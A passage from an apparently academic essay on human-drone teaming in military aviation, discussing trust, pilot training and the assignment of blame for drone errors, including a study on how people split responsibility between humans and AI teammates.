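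However, Hepworth and colleagues don't think mutual trust applies to machines, because a machine can't return the confidence a commander may gain in it. They would still delegate a great deal to a machine they don't regard as a full colleague. The National Academies call AI a teammate and also insist on human oversight. So a designer can't infer from the word "teammate" how much freedom a drone should have.

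The argument over training is about where a pilot's knowledge of the agent should come from. Klein and colleagues observe that members of skilled teams become predictable to each other through long experience, while organisations with high turnover rely on explicit procedures. Wood wants pilots to have long experience with the agent, whereas the manual that Search proposes is closer to a set of procedures. Squadrons regularly change both their pilots and their software, so they will probably need written procedures even if Wood is right about the value of familiarity.

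These writers all agree that the machine isn't to blame, but they differ on which people are. Wood concentrates on the handler, while Shneiderman includes the designers and their companies. Hepworth and colleagues point to the chain of decisions that leads to any deployment. If the pilot in the example sent the drone into conditions where it was known to wander, the pilot deserves much of the blame. If an update made every drone in the fleet turn the same way, the people who wrote, tested and approved the update deserve most of it. Wood's comparison is weakest in the second case, because dog handlers don't have to answer for faults that someone else introduced overnight.

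Some evidence suggests that people tend to blame the human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, gave about 1,800 people short accounts of a bank's lending team making a harmful mistake, without revealing which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to the human when the other member was an AI than when it was another person. This happened even when they imagined themselves as the human. They seem to have seen the AI as less free to choose.

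The researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance, and a loan office is very different from a cockpit. Both versions also described a team, so the studies can't show what effect the word "teammate" has. Still, they raise the possibility that a pilot will get too much blame for a drone's mistake rather than too little. An investigator could guard against this by first establishing what the pilot could see and what orders the drone would have accepted when it turned away.
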